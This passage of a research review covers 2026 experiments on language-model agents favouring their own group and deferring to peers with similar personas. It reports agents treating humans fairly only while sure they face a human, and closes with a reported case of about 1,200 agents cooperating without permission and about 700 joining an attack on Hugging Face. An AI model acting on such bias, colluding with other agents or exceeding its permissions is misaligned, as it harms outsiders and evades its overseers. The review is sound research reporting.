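Chen then replaced the ten real rounds with scripts. In one, each group favoured its own members; in another, everyone split the points equally; and in a third, the agent's own group favoured the other group. The agents could keep points and saw no group labels in the test, but they knew from the script which group each peer belonged to. The table gives the favouritism of seven of the 18 models, with the effect of the label alone for comparison.

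| Model | Label only, giving is free | Label only, giving has a cost | Saw groups favour themselves | Saw equal splits | Saw own group favour the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.2 | 4.4 | 8.2 | 1.2 | −8.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 0 | 5.6 | 0 | −6.7 |
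| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | −3.2 |

After equal splits, all fifteen OpenAI models showed favouritism of between 0 and 1.6 points. After a script in which their own group favoured the other group, all fifteen did the same. GPT-6 Astra had seemed unbiased only because it opened every game with an equal split, so its games never included any other kind. Claude Opus 5.5 was the one clear exception to this pattern of copying, since it copied generosity toward the other group much more readily than favouritism toward its own.

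Chen concludes that the agents conform to what they have seen their group do and have no lasting attachment to the group. This also answers a common objection to such experiments, that a language model may just be repeating psychology studies it has read. A model that did so would favour its own group whatever the script. But human writing also describes many people who follow the crowd, so the conformity may come from there.

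Repayment could explain part of the reversal. Teammates who favour the other group give an agent less than an equal share, and the agent may be returning that treatment. But repayment can't explain all of it, because most models also favoured their own group when the script showed only their own past gifts. They were continuing a pattern, regardless of how others had treated them.

Chen tested the two explanations against each other by scripting a society in which each group favoured its own members, but the insider the agent could give to had been stingy to it and the outsider had been generous. Eleven models gave more to the generous outsider, and the four smallest still gave more to the insider. This fits Montrey and Shultz's model. Agents that can keep track of individuals have less need to rely on group membership, while agents without this ability treat a generous outsider like any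 other outsider. When Chen replaced the names of familiar peers with new ones and hid the labels, the bias fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 models, since the agents had no remaining basis for favouring anyone.

Another of Chen's experiments came closer to testing the effect of conflict by having agents read that the other group had excluded, blamed and robbed theirs for five rounds. This had no general effect on favouritism, which rose by 2.4 points on GPT-4o and fell by 2 on GPT-5.1. GPT-6 Astra reported a stronger bond with its group and gave more to the peers it knew, but it treated members it had never met exactly as before.

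Mistreatment by an agent's own group had a much clearer effect. On most models, agents that two members of their group had targeted while the rest went along kept 8 or 9 of their ten points instead of giving more to the other group. The victim's attachment to its group recovered more when the other members publicly reprimanded the two offenders than when the victim received an apology or got its points back. Few agents left their group when Chen offered them a free move to another one, but agents whose move Chen scripted soon favoured strangers with the new group's label over strangers with the old one.

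The size of these effects depends on how the instructions are worded. Rewriting them in plain prose removed the effect of history on GPT-4.1 mini, and Chen claims a robust effect only for the nine stronger models. Most conditions had only eight societies. The experiments gave agents no way to take points from anyone, so they show neglect of outsiders but can't show hostility.

### Whose answers agents believe

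Favouritism can also affect which information agents accept. Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Tribe*, gave language models detailed personas and asked them questions with known answers. After a model had answered correctly on its own, it received answers from two peers, one with a similar persona and one with a very different persona. Even when both peers were wrong, the model switched more often to the similar peer's answer. The effect grew as the two peers differed more in their similarity to the model, and almost disappeared when the researchers removed the descriptions of the peers.

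In experiments by Lei and colleagues with no rival team, models lost accuracy by favouring peers with personas similar to their own. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 mostly ignored the right answer when it came from the dissimilar peer. Telling the models to judge arguments on their merits and disregard identity reduced the bias more than the two other remedies tested. Models with similar personas may also tend to find the same answers plausible, but that can't explain the whole effect, because models accepted the same wrong answer more often when it came from the similar peer.

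### When the outsiders are human

The groups in these experiments are either arbitrary or made up of invented characters, but Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, divided agents from humans. Their agents were 64 copies of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Each agent chose one of 13 numbered ways to divide points between two others and received nothing itself. Low numbers favoured the insider, high numbers the outsider, and option 7 treated them equally.

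In one set of options, option 7 gave both recipients 12 points, option 4 gave the insider 15 and the outsider 9, and option 1 gave the insider 18 and the outsider 6. Two other sets changed how much the outsider lost for each point the insider gained. When both recipients came from the same group, the agents' average choice was always close to 7. The next table shows their average choice when one recipient was an insider and the other an outsider.

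| Outsider's loss for each point the insider gains | Outsider is another agent | Outsider is a human | Agent doubts that the outsider is human |
|---|---|---|---|
| About two points | 4.67 | 6.73 | 6.02 to 6.53 |
| One point | 4.17 | 6.72 | 2.88 to 6.38 |
| About half a point | 2.84 | 6.95 | 2.22 to 6.16 |

The agents clearly favoured their own group over other agents, and this bias grew over repeated trials. It disappeared when the outsiders were humans, but returned in all three sets of options when the agents doubted that the outsiders were human. The last column gives a range because Wang and colleagues created this doubt in several ways, some of which had only a small effect. At its strongest, the bias was larger than the bias against other agents in two of the three sets. A prototype safeguard against such doubts brought the agents' choices back to the middle.

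Some of these choices left outsiders worse off than a fair choice would have. In the set with the largest penalty, the fair option, 7, gave both recipients nothing, while option 5 gave the insider 4 points and took 5 from the outsider. The average choice was 4.67, slightly harsher than option 5. But an agent that wanted to hurt outsiders, or gave their losses no weight, would have chosen option 1. The bias was also weakest where favouring the insider hurt outsiders most, which suggests that the agents gave those losses some weight. This reading is tentative because the insider's gains also differed between the sets.

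Wang and colleagues think that the models learned from human writing both a tendency to favour their own side and a norm of treating humans fairly, and that the norm works only while a model believes it is dealing with a human. Their results fit this explanation, but the word "human" might instead make a model more careful in general or lead it to suspect a test.

The set-up also blurs the division between agents and humans that it is meant to study. Each agent's instructions described it as a student at a boarding school, with a name, an age and hobbies, so it was playing a human character. The humans on the other side were simulated too. It is therefore hard to say whether a model favored the other agents as its own kind or only as classmates.

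The agents also lost nothing by giving, a condition that made the effect of labels look larger in Chen's experiments. On GPT-4o mini, the label's effect fell from 2.7 points to 1.5 when agents could keep points for themselves. If the agents here could keep points, their bias against other agents might shrink, but their fair treatment of humans might also weaken. An experiment that let the agents keep points, with humans on the other side in some runs and agents in others, would test both.

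*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes a case in which cooperating agents also harmed real outsiders with no rival team present. It found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents cooperated without permission during a test and that about 700 of them joined an attack on an outside company, Hugging Face.
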